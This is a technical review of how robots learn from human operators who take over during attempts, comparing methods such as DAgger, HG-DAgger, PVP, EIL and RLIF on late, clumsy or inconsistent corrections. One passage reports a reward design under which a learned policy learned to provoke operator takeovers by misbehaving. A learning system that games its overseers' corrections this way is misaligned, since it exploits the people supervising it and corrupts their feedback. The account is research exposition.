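# Imperfect human correctors in robot learning: late takeovers, inconsistent corrections and operator fatigue

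## How a person corrects a learning robot, and what can go wrong

Many robots now learn a task by attempting it while a human operator watches. The operator can take control at any moment, steer the robot out of trouble and hand control back. A learning algorithm then uses the recording of the attempt to improve the robot's behaviour. Roboticists call this human-in-the-loop learning, and they apply it to arms on workbenches, humanoid robots and cars. Most of the algorithms assume an operator who is prompt, skilled, consistent and never tired. Real operators sometimes fall short in each of these ways, and researchers disagree about how a robot should learn from them.

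A learning robot's behaviour comes from a policy, the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. A robot arm's policy typically takes in camera images and the arm's position several times a second and outputs a small gripper movement. The largest policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that also take in a written instruction.

### Why copying a person is not enough

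The simplest way to get a policy is behaviour cloning, which copies a person. An operator steers the robot through the task dozens of times with a 3D mouse or a headset, and training fits the policy to the actions recorded in each situation. It works in many settings and requires no scoring of the robot's attempts and no risky practice.

Competent operators seldom let a gripper wander five centimetres off line, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of recovering from such an error. The copied policy does wander, because no copy is exact. One small error puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike anything in the recordings, where the policy is less accurate and makes a bigger error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the standard name, covariate shift, for this difference between the distribution of situations in the training data and the distribution of situations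 that come up when the policy runs.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows that if a copied policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator visited, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps. The bound grows with the square of T because each of the T steps carries a chance ε of a first mistake, which may spoil every remaining step, up to T of them. For example, a policy that errs once in a thousand steps would average 0.12 mistakes per attempt at a 120-step task if one error never led to others, or about one mistake every eight attempts. In the worst case, it would average 120² × 0.001 = 14.4 mistakes per attempt.

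That figure is an upper limit. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that practitioners have often found plain cloning effective. It also argues that popular test problems are of the easy kind, so good scores on them are weak evidence about performance on real-world tasks.

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed letting the policy act, seeing where it ends up, and asking the expert what to do there. The training data then cover the situations that the policy's own errors lead to. The expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of its square, if a good operator could recover from any single mistake within a few steps.

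People answer such questions badly. Someone who turns a steering wheel while the car does something else gets no useful feedback, and Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this makes the answers worse. In their method, the person instead takes over completely, for as long as the person sees fit. A lot of later work follows that pattern.

### Why the robot cannot simply practise alone

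Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) observe in *π*0.6* that a policy that imitates demonstrations can at best match them, and that controlling a robot remotely is slow and clumsy.

Reinforcement learning removes that limit because the robot learns from the results of its own attempts. It needs a task reward, a numerical signal of success or failure that does not depend on whether a person stepped in. The reward is usually sparse. For example, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) taught robots to assemble parts of a computer and an IKEA shelf, and trained an image classifier to give a reward only when the job is complete.

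A sparse reward leaves a gap of perhaps a hundred actions between a good move and the signal that it was good. The critic fills the gap. It is a learned estimate of how much future reward follows from a state or an action, and training pushes the estimate for each action towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here Q is the critic, s and a are the current situation and action, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy would choose there, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over many updates, credit for a success spreads from the last step back to the earlier ones.

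Because robot time is expensive, the algorithm stores experience in a log of past situations, actions and rewards, and trains on it repeatedly. What goes into the log and how often training draws on each part matter a good deal. Luo and colleagues keep two logs and sample equally from both. The operator's corrections go into both logs, while the policy's own steps go into only one.

A robot learns far too slowly this way without human help. Most algorithms need millions of interactions to reach a usable policy, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a review of the field. At ten actions a second, one million actions take almost 28 hours of uninterrupted movement, not counting the time spent putting objects back. Much of the early movement is close to random, and it wears out hardware and can hurt people. Gao, Gautam and colleagues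 (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan. The robots of Luo and colleagues never succeeded when they had no demonstrations or corrections to start from.

An operator can help with both difficulties by stopping dangerous movements and by guiding the robot through the part of the task that random movement would almost never get right. The robot then receives a reward that the critic can learn from.

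### An example episode

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A robot arm has to push a plug into a socket, and its policy chooses ten actions a second. For the first four seconds, the arm carries the plug towards the socket. At step 40 the policy begins to steer too far left, and soon the plug is scraping against the plate beside the socket. The operator, one hand on a 3D mouse, takes over at step 55. At first the mouse and the arm do not feel aligned, and the operator pauses, pulls the plug back, and nudges it the wrong way once. From step 65 the operator's movements become purposeful, and by step 89 the plug is squarely in front of the socket. The operator lets go at step 90, the policy pushes the plug in, and the task succeeds at step 120.

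| Steps | Time | Who controls the robot | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | 0–4.0 s | Policy | The arm carries the plug towards the socket |
| 40–54 | 4.0–5.5 s | Policy | The error begins and grows |
| 55–64 | 5.5–6.5 s | Operator | Hesitant adaptation |
| 65–89 | 6.5–9.0 s | Operator | Real recovery |
| 90–120 | 9.0–12.0 s | Policy | The policy finishes, with success at step 120 |

The takeover is the moment the operator takes control from the policy, here step 55. The lag is the time from the start of the robot's error to the takeover, here 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds. The pre-takeover actions are the policy's actions in the seconds before step 55. The correction is the sequence of operator actions from takeover to hand-back, here 35 actions. The first ten form the adaptation stage, in which the operator is still adjusting to the robot's pose and makes little progress. The term "adaptation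 stage" comes from *ROVE* (2026), a training method for humanoid robots that divides each episode into the policy's run, the adaptation and the recovery.

Something also has to decide when control changes hands, and that something is the gate. If g equals 1 while the operator has control and 0 otherwise, the action that the robot carries out is

g × (operator's action) + (1 − g) × (policy's action).

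In the plug episode the operator sets g. In other systems a fixed rule or a learned model does.

The robot's computer logs the switch at step 55, the switch at step 90 and the reward at step 120. It logs no such event at step 40 or step 65, because no button marks the start of an error or the end of a hesitation. An algorithm that needs either boundary has to estimate it or get it from a person.

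### Three ways in which operators fall short

The first problem in the plug episode is the late takeover, since a very alert operator might have stepped in at step 43. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give several reasons for delay, including distraction, errors that become visible only after they have added up, and growing trust in a policy that has recovered from small slips before. In their example, a robot vehicle veers off its path and the operator steps in just before it hits a tree. The recording shows how to avoid a tree but may show nothing about how to stay on the path. Likewise, the correction in the plug episode begins with the plug already jammed against the plate, so it contains no example of the right action at step 40. Late takeovers can also be dangerous, and Kelly and colleagues warn that their method does not suit settings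 where the person cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it.

The correction itself may also be poor or inconsistent. An action is suboptimal if it earns less expected task reward than the best available action, and most of the movements from step 55 to step 64 are suboptimal. Practice does not fully prevent this: *ROVE* reports that even highly skilled operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back after a takeover. A humanoid with fingers is harder to take over smoothly than an arm with a simple gripper, so the ten bad steps in the example might be too few for one robot and too many for another.

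Inconsistency is harder to see because it only shows across two or more episodes. Suppose the plug jams again in the same way an hour later, and this time the operator brings it round from above instead of from the right. Either route works, but a simple policy trained on both may learn a movement halfway between them that fails. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that people acted much alike when picking up an object but much less so when the task called for precision, which is often when a robot needs help.

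The table leaves out fatigue because it builds up over a whole session. If the plug episode took place ten minutes into a shift, the same error at step 40 might, three hours later, bring a takeover at step 70 and twenty fumbling steps instead of ten. Most algorithms would treat the two corrections as equally good. Operators have good reason to tire. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes current systems as requiring a skilled operator who monitors training continuously, and *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists cognitive fatigue among the limits on how long training can go on. Equipment also matters. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), people who steered robots by looking at a screen lasted about 62 minutes before discomfort, compared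 with 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset.

### Two questions for the learning algorithm

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) describes the operator as two mathematical functions, one for when the person steps in and one for what the person does afterwards. An algorithm that learns from the operator has to interpret both.

The operator took over at step 55, so something was probably wrong before then, but the log does not show when the trouble began. An algorithm that labels the last second before the takeover as bad marks steps 45 to 54 and misses the first five bad actions. One that labels the last three seconds catches all 15 bad actions but also mislabels 15 good ones. Ignoring the takeover and using only the outcome has a different problem, because this episode ended in success. With γ at 0.99 and a reward of 1 at step 120, a critic that simply summed the discounted rewards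 that followed each action would score the first bad action at about 0.45 and the operator's first action at about 0.52. The two scores are close, and the bad action's score is far too high, because the policy on its own would probably have kept scraping the plate.

The other question is how to interpret the operator's actions. If they are the right actions for those situations, the policy should reproduce all 35. But ten of them are hesitation, and a policy that copied them exactly would hesitate too. The actions might instead be one of several workable routes, or a rough hint about where to look for a better one. The right interpretation can differ between step 57 and step 80 of the same correction, and the log contains nothing that distinguishes the two steps.

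Researchers have taken four main approaches to these questions. Some train the robot to copy the corrections, reasoning that a person who takes over is showing the robot what it should have done. Others learn from the timing of the takeover, because the decision to step in can be good evidence that the policy was failing even when the rescue itself is clumsy. A third group uses the task reward to train a critic that separates useful actions from useless ones, whoever produced them, and some versions defer more to the operator in situations where operators act alike. A fourth group improves the operator's controls, displays and working hours so that there are fewer late and clumsy corrections to interpret.

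## The view that corrections are good examples to copy

The simplest way to use a correction is to treat it as a demonstration that starts from an awkward state. The operator stepped in after seeing the policy go wrong, so the operator's actions are probably better than what the policy was about to do, and they may be close to the best available. Training then repeats behaviour cloning on a larger set of recordings, without a task reward or a critic.

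Robot developers still treat corrections as good examples to copy. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a vision-language-action model for desktop tasks, trains on corrections from attempts that succeeded. These corrections improved both models that Meituan's team tested on three real tasks. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a model that folds clothes, trains on what operators do after they take over from a robot that looks unsafe, unstable or clearly bad at the task.

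### Labels for the robot's own mistakes

The theoretical case goes back to the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011 and named DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". In each round, the expert's answers about the policy's own situations join all the earlier data, and the policy trains again. A policy π trained to agree with the expert in the situations that it reaches by itself satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

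Here J is the expected total cost of an attempt, π\* is the expert, T is the number of steps, and ε is the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in a situation that the policy's own actions led to. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every action after it.

In the proof, the expert first performs the whole task, and the steps are then handed over to the policy one at a time, from the beginning. Each handed-over step adds mistakes only if the policy picks a different action from the expert, which happens with average probability ε, and it then adds at most u. The expected total over T steps is therefore at most uTε. In the 120-step task with one error per thousand steps, if any error takes at most five steps to undo, the policy makes at most 5 × 120 × 0.001 = 0.6 extra mistakes per attempt, compared with 14.4 in the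 worst case for plain copying. This comparison slightly favors DAgger because it assumes that the policy is equally accurate in the odd situations that its own errors create. If some errors are impossible to undo, u can grow as large as T and the advantage disappears.

In early experiments with a racing game, a policy trained to copy a person's steering did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off the track.

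The bound compares the policy with the expert, so it guarantees only that the policy will be nearly as good as whoever supplies the labels.

### Why the operator decides when to take over

Labelling every step is tedious. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second task with 20 actions a second needs 600 labels per attempt.

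DAgger can also share control, tossing a weighted coin at each step to decide whether the expert's action or the policy's goes to the robot. Kelly and colleagues objected that this feels to the person like a lag in the controls. They pointed to aviation, where pilots who sense that a system is interfering with their inputs tend to overcorrect. Their own method, HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated"), avoids the problem because control never switches back and forth during a correction. In each round the new training data are

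D = {(oₜ, aₜ) : gₜ = 1}

where oₜ is what the robot sensed at step t, aₜ is the operator's action, and gₜ is the gate. The next policy trains on these pairs together with all the earlier data. The policy's own actions are not used at all.

Kelly and colleagues tested the rule in 2018 on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All the methods started from 10,000 recorded steps of human driving and added about 2,000 per round for five rounds. In the final tests, the HG-DAgger policy never left the road or hit anything. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. These counts are small, and the team said it had too little on-road data for firm conclusions. The simulated runs were more informative. In those runs, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more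 of the time, as one would expect if shared control was spoiling the labels.

### What to do with the rest of the recording

HG-DAgger discards everything that the policy did by itself, including the parts that went well. Mandlekar and colleagues argued that this lets the next policy drift away from the current one and make a fresh set of mistakes that no correction covers. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps both kinds of data and draws equal numbers of examples from each. The training loss is

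‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

with operator steps (s_I, a_I) and policy steps (s_R, a_R). Operator steps are usually the scarcer kind, so each one counts for more. The reasoning is that people tend to take over where a task demands a precise sequence of movements, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, and let go once the robot is through.

They also derived the method from reinforcement learning. In each round, the operator uses takeovers to edit the policy's attempts into a set of episodes q that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

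E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ p_π)

R(τ) is the reward earned in episode τ, and the KL term measures how far the edited episodes are from those the policy would produce alone. The policy then clones the edited episodes. Alternating the two steps raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the policy's expected reward. This is probably the best argument for copying corrections, since it shows how plain imitation can improve a policy even when nobody measures the reward. The argument holds only if the operator's edits make the episodes better.

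In the 2020 experiments, operators steered a simulated arm with a smartphone. On the coffee task, with three operators, the method reached 87.5% success, against 69.6% for HG-DAgger and 64.9% for training on the same amount of complete demonstrations. On a threading task with one operator, the method reached 87.3% even when trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger, while HG-DAgger reached 75.3% on the same data, so the gain came from the training rule rather than from better data.

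Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, refined the weights further. Their system, Sirius, sorts every recorded step into one of four classes and gives each class c the weight

w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the share of the data that the class makes up and P\*(c) is the share that it should have. Corrections get a target share of one half. Pre-takeover actions get zero, on the reasoning that a takeover means the operator had lost trust in what the robot was doing. Demonstrations keep their true share, and the policy's other actions get the remainder. Suppose that a dataset consists of 20% demonstrations, 10% corrections, 5% pre-takeover actions and 65% other policy actions. The weights come to 1, 5, 0 and about 0.46.

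Liu and colleagues set the pre-takeover window at 15 actions because their operator took about two seconds to react. After three rounds of use and retraining, Sirius did better than intervention-weighted regression on all four tasks, two simulated and two real. Success peaked when corrections made up half of the training mix and fell when the share was smaller or larger. The team thinks too small a share makes too little use of the corrections, and too large a share leaves the policy with too little variety.

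They also ran a reinforcement learning method on the same data, and it did worse. One reason they gave is that the operator rescues every attempt, so every recorded episode ends in success and a critic has little data on failure to learn from. This is a serious argument for copying, at least for robots that learn from recordings of supervised work.

### The three rules applied to the plug

Here is what each rule does with the plug episode, assuming a 15-action window for Sirius.

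| Steps | HG-DAgger | Intervention-weighted regression | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39, policy carries the plug | Ignores | Copies, low weight | Copies, low weight |
| 40–54, error grows | Ignores | Copies, low weight | Ignores |
| 55–64, operator hesitates | Copies | Copies, high weight | Copies, high weight |
| 65–89, operator recovers | Copies | Copies, high weight | Copies, high weight |
| 90–120, policy finishes | Ignores | Copies, low weight | Copies, low weight |

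HG-DAgger copies 35 steps, ten of them hesitation, and has no labels for the 15 steps when the error grew. DAgger was designed to cover situations like those 15 steps. Its linear bound requires the policy to agree with the expert in the states the policy visits. HG-DAgger collects labels only after the operator notices a problem, so the bound does not automatically apply to it.

Intervention-weighted regression trains on the bad steps as if they were good ones. This episode has 86 policy steps and 35 operator steps, so the method gives each fumble with the 3D mouse about two and a half times the weight of a policy step. Sirius drops the bad steps only because the lag in this episode happens to equal its window. All three rules give steps 57 and 80 the same weight.

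### A weaker claim: better than the robot

A weaker assumption is that the operator's action at each corrected step is better than the action the policy would have taken, even if it is not near-optimal. The log can include both actions for comparison if the policy keeps computing its own proposals while the operator drives.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, built the comparison into a critic. Their method, PVP, first appeared in 2023. For each operator-controlled step, training pushes the critic's score for the operator's action a_h towards +1 and its score for the policy's overruled proposal a_n towards −1:

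|Q(s, a_h) − 1|² + |Q(s, a_n) + 1|²

All steps, including uncorrected ones, also go through the usual critic update without the reward term, Q(s, a) ← γ Q(s′, a′). This spreads the scores from corrected situations to the ones that lead to them. The policy learns to choose the actions the critic scores highest.

A plain reward of +1 for operator steps would be simpler, but when Peng and colleagues tried something like it, it failed completely. The overruled proposals never ran on the robot, so there is no next situation from which to compute their value. The −1 for those proposals therefore drops out, leaving only a reward for being corrected, and the policy learned to provoke takeovers by misbehaving.

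In a driving simulator with real people at the keyboard, PVP reached its destination in 86% of test drives after 40,000 training steps, about 14,600 of them under human control. Intervention-weighted regression did so in 47% and HG-DAgger in 5%. The team ran the competing methods fewer times, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Without the spreading step, PVP's success rate fell to 22%.

In the plug episode, however, the spreading step makes all 15 bad steps look good, because they lead to a situation where the operator did something good. Once the critic scores the best action at step 55 near +1, the update gives the policy's action at step 54 a score of about 0.99, and the action at step 40 a score of 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. The same mistake would get −1 labels only if the operator took over earlier in other attempts.

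The comparison also works without a critic. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, pair each short run of movements that the policy proposed during a takeover with the movements that the robot actually made from the same position. Training then lowers the imitation loss ℓ on the real movements A⁺ relative to the loss on the rejected ones A⁻:

−log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

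σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. The policy clones only the original demonstrations, and the corrections enter purely as the preferred half of a pair. The method raised average success from 44% with HG-DAgger to 70% for one type of policy, though it also gave operators a preview of the robot's next movements, so the training rule may deserve only part of the credit. A variant in *Meituan-Robotics-0* that also trains on paired good and bad segments beat HG-DAgger at plugging in an Ethernet cable.

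### PVP on real robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, moved PVP from simulation to real robots. Their version, PVP4Real, trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot from scratch, without a reward. The wheeled robot learned to use colour and depth images to drive down a corridor, avoid obstacles and people, and stop when someone jumped out. Both robots learned to follow a walking person. Each run took 2,000 steps, with about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including overheads.

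In tests of 20 trials each, the corridor robot succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, while a policy cloned from a similar number of demonstration steps succeeded 25% to 60% of the time. The four-legged robot passed every trial of every following test, including a sharp turn that it had not seen in training and on which the cloned policy always failed.

That is impressive for a quarter of an hour, but the real-robot comparison is only with cloned demonstrations. It shows that learning from the robot's own mistakes beats copying ordinary driving, as DAgger's argument predicts, but not that the critic beats copying the corrections. The controls were also easy. The operator chose a forward speed and a turning speed five times a second, which a person with a joystick can do nearly perfectly. Steering a gripper through a tight insertion is much harder.

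PVP4Real also adds a cloning term to the policy's training, on the grounds that human actions can be assumed to be optimal. This again replaces the weaker claim with the stronger one.

### What the operator has to be like

All of these methods need a skilled operator. Peng and colleagues state that PVP assumes the person always demonstrates desired actions, and they report that poor human behaviour damages learning. Their participants practised until they had completed at least ten successful drives. Real corrections may not meet this standard. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored some and found them worse than complete demonstrations.

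How much consistency matters depends on the policy. Intervention-weighted regression minimizes squared error, which averages the recorded actions and so blends the operator's two routes for freeing the plug. Sirius uses a policy that outputs a mixture of several likely actions, which can keep both routes. But someone still has to demonstrate each route often enough for the policy to learn it.

Prompt takeovers matter most for HG-DAgger, which learns nothing from the seconds before a takeover. Jiang and colleagues point out that when a takeover comes after an error, the correction consists partly of recovery movements, and that a policy trained on many such corrections may start making those movements when nothing is wrong. PVP also assumes that the operator stays available and attentive throughout training. This was easy in its experiments, where sessions lasted at most an hour and were followed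 by at least three hours of rest.

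## The view that the moment of takeover is the real signal

HG-DAgger ignores the seconds before a takeover, and Sirius gives them no weight. Other researchers think those seconds, and the operator's decision to take over, are the most useful part of the recording, mainly because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. For example, someone who cannot drive can still tell when a car is drifting out of its lane.

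Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, make the argument with a self-driving car whose safety driver takes over just before a collision and slams on the brakes. A policy that copies this correction learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn not to get that close. It can learn this from the timing of the takeover, which shows that something was wrong with the driving before that point, however clumsily the driver brakes.

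The absence of a takeover is also informative. If an operator watches forty steps without intervening, those steps were probably acceptable. Mandlekar and colleagues had already described the takeover as an implicit reward signal in 2020, though their method copied the operator's actions. Learning from when takeovers happen also requires less of the operator, who in principle needs only a stop button. And a policy that learns to avoid takeovers can become better than the operator, unlike one that copies the operator.

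### Marking the steps before a takeover as bad

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) built a training method on this idea, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). The method assumes that the operator has a region of acceptable behaviour in mind, lets the robot continue while it stays inside that region, and takes over as soon as it goes outside. The robot can act differently from the operator as long as the operator sees no need to step in.

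EIL labels the last few policy steps before a takeover as bad and the earlier ones as acceptable. The operator's own steps are examples to copy. Training then looks for a score Q(s, a) that satisfies these conditions:

Q(s, a) ≤ B for acceptable steps

Q(s, a) > B for bad steps

Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for operator steps, where a′ is any other action

Here Q is a cost, so the policy picks the action with the lowest Q. B is a fixed threshold, which the team set to zero. Training penalizes each violated condition in proportion to the size of the violation. With only the third condition, the method amounts to HG-DAgger.

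Spencer and colleagues extended DAgger's theory to these penalties. Over many rounds of training, the best policy found has an expected penalty close to that of the best single score function for all the data. The result also holds for the first two conditions alone, so a stop button could be enough. HG-DAgger has a matching guarantee, but it only covers how well the policy imitates recoveries, so a policy that imitates every recovery perfectly could still need rescuing constantly.

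The EIL experiments used a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. The last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, were labelled as bad. The car planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually been heading for trouble for about that long.

In simulation, EIL learned from fewer samples than HG-DAgger, DAgger or plain cloning. The results with a human operator and the real car were mixed. On a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 560 recorded steps, 223 of them from the operator, while EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 from the operator. HG-DAgger's final policy also kept slightly further from obstacles, but it weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's. HG-DAgger probably steered less smoothly because it had trained mostly on abrupt recoveries, while EIL had also trained on the smooth stretches where the operator did not intervene.

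The operator's strictness also matters. When the team varied it in simulation, a very strict operator kept the car from getting into varied situations and had to supply more samples, while a very lenient one gave it too little to learn from. In the real tests, the human operator had instructions to step in as consistently as possible. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, added a test with an inconsistent operator, a neural network that decided when to take over in a racing game and often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues concluded that an inconsistent or suboptimal operator limits how good the policy can become. The operator's skill matters because EIL still copies the operator's actions.

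### Turning the takeover into a reward

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), proposed in 2023, does not use the window. It gives a reward of −1 to the action just before each takeover and 0 to everything else, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning. The critic's usual update propagates the penalty to earlier actions, just as it would propagate a reward for success. RLIF also logs the operator's actions but does not assume that they are good.

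The theory separates what the operator can do from what the operator can judge. The operator steers according to one policy, with value V_exp, but judges the robot against a reference policy, with value V_ref, which may be much better. "Value" here means expected total reward on the true task, which the algorithm never sees. The operator takes over with some probability above one half whenever the robot's action looks worse than the operator's own by more than a margin δ, and with a probability below one half otherwise. The theory also assumes that neither the operator's own policy nor the reference policy would trigger a takeover in this sense. The learned policy, with value V, then satisfies

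V\* − V ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

V\* is the best possible value, and ε measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from the operator's or the reference's, taking the larger of the two rates. The corresponding bound for DAgger has only V\* − V_exp in place of the minimum.

Suppose the best possible value is 100, the operator's own steering would earn 60, and the operator judges the robot like someone who would earn 95. With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 5. DAgger's bound then allows a shortfall of 45, and RLIF's allows 10. These bounds describe worst cases, so they do not show that RLIF will do better on a particular task. They also assume that the operator's judgement extends to every situation the robot gets into.

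In simulation, the team tested operators of different skill on a walking robot, a hopping robot and a robotic hand that turns a pen. On the walking task, with an operator at about 20% of the reference score, RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger reached 12, where 100 is the reference score. On the hopping task, with a 15% operator, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger reached 25. When the weak operator on the walking task took over at random moments, RLIF's score fell to 19, so most of the benefit came from the timing of the takeovers.

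However, those weak operators had excellent judgement about when to step in, because the team gave them a separate value function for that decision. On the walking task with the 20% operator, a mediocre value function cut the score from 103 to 67, and a poor one cut it to 34. The simulations therefore show how much a clumsy operator with good judgement can teach a robot, but not how common such operators are.

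In the real-robot tests, a human operator used a 3D mouse, and training began with five suboptimal recorded attempts. RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance in about 20 minutes, including resets, and then succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time. These were strong results for 2023, and training used no measure of task success.

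### Both methods applied to the plug

The table shows how the two methods treat the plug episode. For RLIF, the blame on a step is the discounted penalty that follows it, with γ = 0.99.

| Steps | What happened | EIL, 5-step window | EIL, 15-step window | EIL, 30-step window | RLIF's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | Policy carries the plug | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | 0.58–0.74 |
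| 25–39 | Policy carries the plug | Acceptable | Acceptable | Bad | 0.75–0.86 |
| 40–49 | Error grows | Acceptable | Bad | Bad | 0.87–0.95 |
| 50–54 | Error grows | Bad | Bad | Bad | 0.96–1.00 |
| 55–64 | Operator hesitates | Copy | Copy | Copy | 0 |
| 65–89 | Operator recovers | Copy | Copy | Copy | 0 |
| 90–120 | Policy finishes | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | 0 |

EIL labels the policy's steps correctly only if its window matches the lag, which was 15 steps here. EIL can also label the start of a correction as a bad situation, which would be right for steps 55 to 64, but it would still copy the operator's actions in those steps.

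RLIF doesn't require choosing a window, but its blame scores barely distinguish bad actions from harmless ones. The first bad action, at step 40, gets 0.87, and the harmless action just before it gets 0.86. Even the first action of the episode gets 0.58. No method could do much better with this rule and a single episode.

More episodes solve the problem. Suppose the policy steers left at step 40 in one attempt out of four and goes straight in the others, and only the left turns lead to takeovers. The critic's average blame for the left turn stays at 0.87, and its blame for going straight is 0. The action at step 0 gets about 0.15, because it comes before a takeover only a quarter of the time. The policy learns to go straight, the takeovers stop, and the blame at step 0 disappears too. Even if every takeover came three seconds later, the blame for the left turn would still be 0.64, so RLIF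 can in principle tolerate some lag if it gets enough attempts. The operator's fumbling is different, because a hesitation that leads to no second takeover gets no blame.

### Modelling why the operator steps in

EIL and RLIF use fixed rules to interpret a takeover. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) instead models the operator's decision to take over and trains the policy through that model. In its example, a household robot moves quickly towards a jar on the edge of a kitchen counter. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the possible damage is greater. The decision also depends on what the person expects the robot to do next, because they don't know its actions in advance.

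If a is the action that the operator would take, the model gives the probability of a takeover as

Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

Q(s, a) is the value of the operator's action, and E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions a′ that the operator expects from the robot. The number c is the effort of taking over, and Φ uses the bell curve to convert the gap between the two values, minus c, to a probability. In the plug episode, suppose that c is 1 and that at step 42 the operator's action looks only 0.2 better than the robot's expected one. The probability of a takeover is Φ(−0.8), or about 21%. If the gap has grown to 2.5 by step 54, the probability is Φ(1.5), or about 93%. A more awkward controller that raised c to 2 would lower the probability at step 54 to about 69%.

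Nobody knows these values of Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık get around this by assuming that the operator chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference in their log probabilities, so the formula needs only the operator's policy. One neural network learns that policy, which the robot will also use, and another learns what the operator expects of the robot. Half of the training loss measures how well the model predicts when takeovers happen, and the other half is ordinary cloning of the operator's actions.

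MILE did at least as well as the competing methods on four simulated tasks after 15 episodes, and RLIF was unreliable with so little data. The setup gave MILE an advantage, because the simulated operators decided when to step in according to MILE's model. On a real arm pushing an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the copying methods hardly improved. In a study with ten people, MILE's model predicted their takeovers better than a plain neural network did. It also beat a rule that always predicted no takeover, but that is easy to do when people step in 30% to 40% of the time.

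The model depends only on the current situation, so it cannot represent a delay between seeing a problem and acting on it. In the plug episode, it would treat the operator's inaction from step 40 to step 54 as evidence that the robot was performing acceptably, although the operator may not have noticed the problem yet. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge a related limitation, which is that people sometimes wait to see whether a robot will recover. They also assume that operators have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

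### Finding where the error began

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to find the bad steps directly. Their method, PACT, starts from HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues used in 2024 to teach robots to assemble computer parts. HIL-SERL learns from a task reward, so whenever the operator rescues an episode, the policy's mistakes get undeserved credit.

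PACT first trains a small model to estimate task progress from the camera images and the arm's position. It trains the model on 20 demonstrations, assuming that progress rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After an episode with a takeover, PACT looks for a point where the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The suspect segment runs from that point until progress has resumed, or until the takeover if it never does.

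PACT then compares the critic's scores for two actions at the moment of takeover, the operator's and the policy's. If the critic prefers the policy's action, it is probably overrating what the policy was doing, and PACT lowers the critic's training targets in the suspect segment by

exp(−3 (t_r − t) / (t_r − t_a)) × (Q(policy's action) − Q(operator's action))

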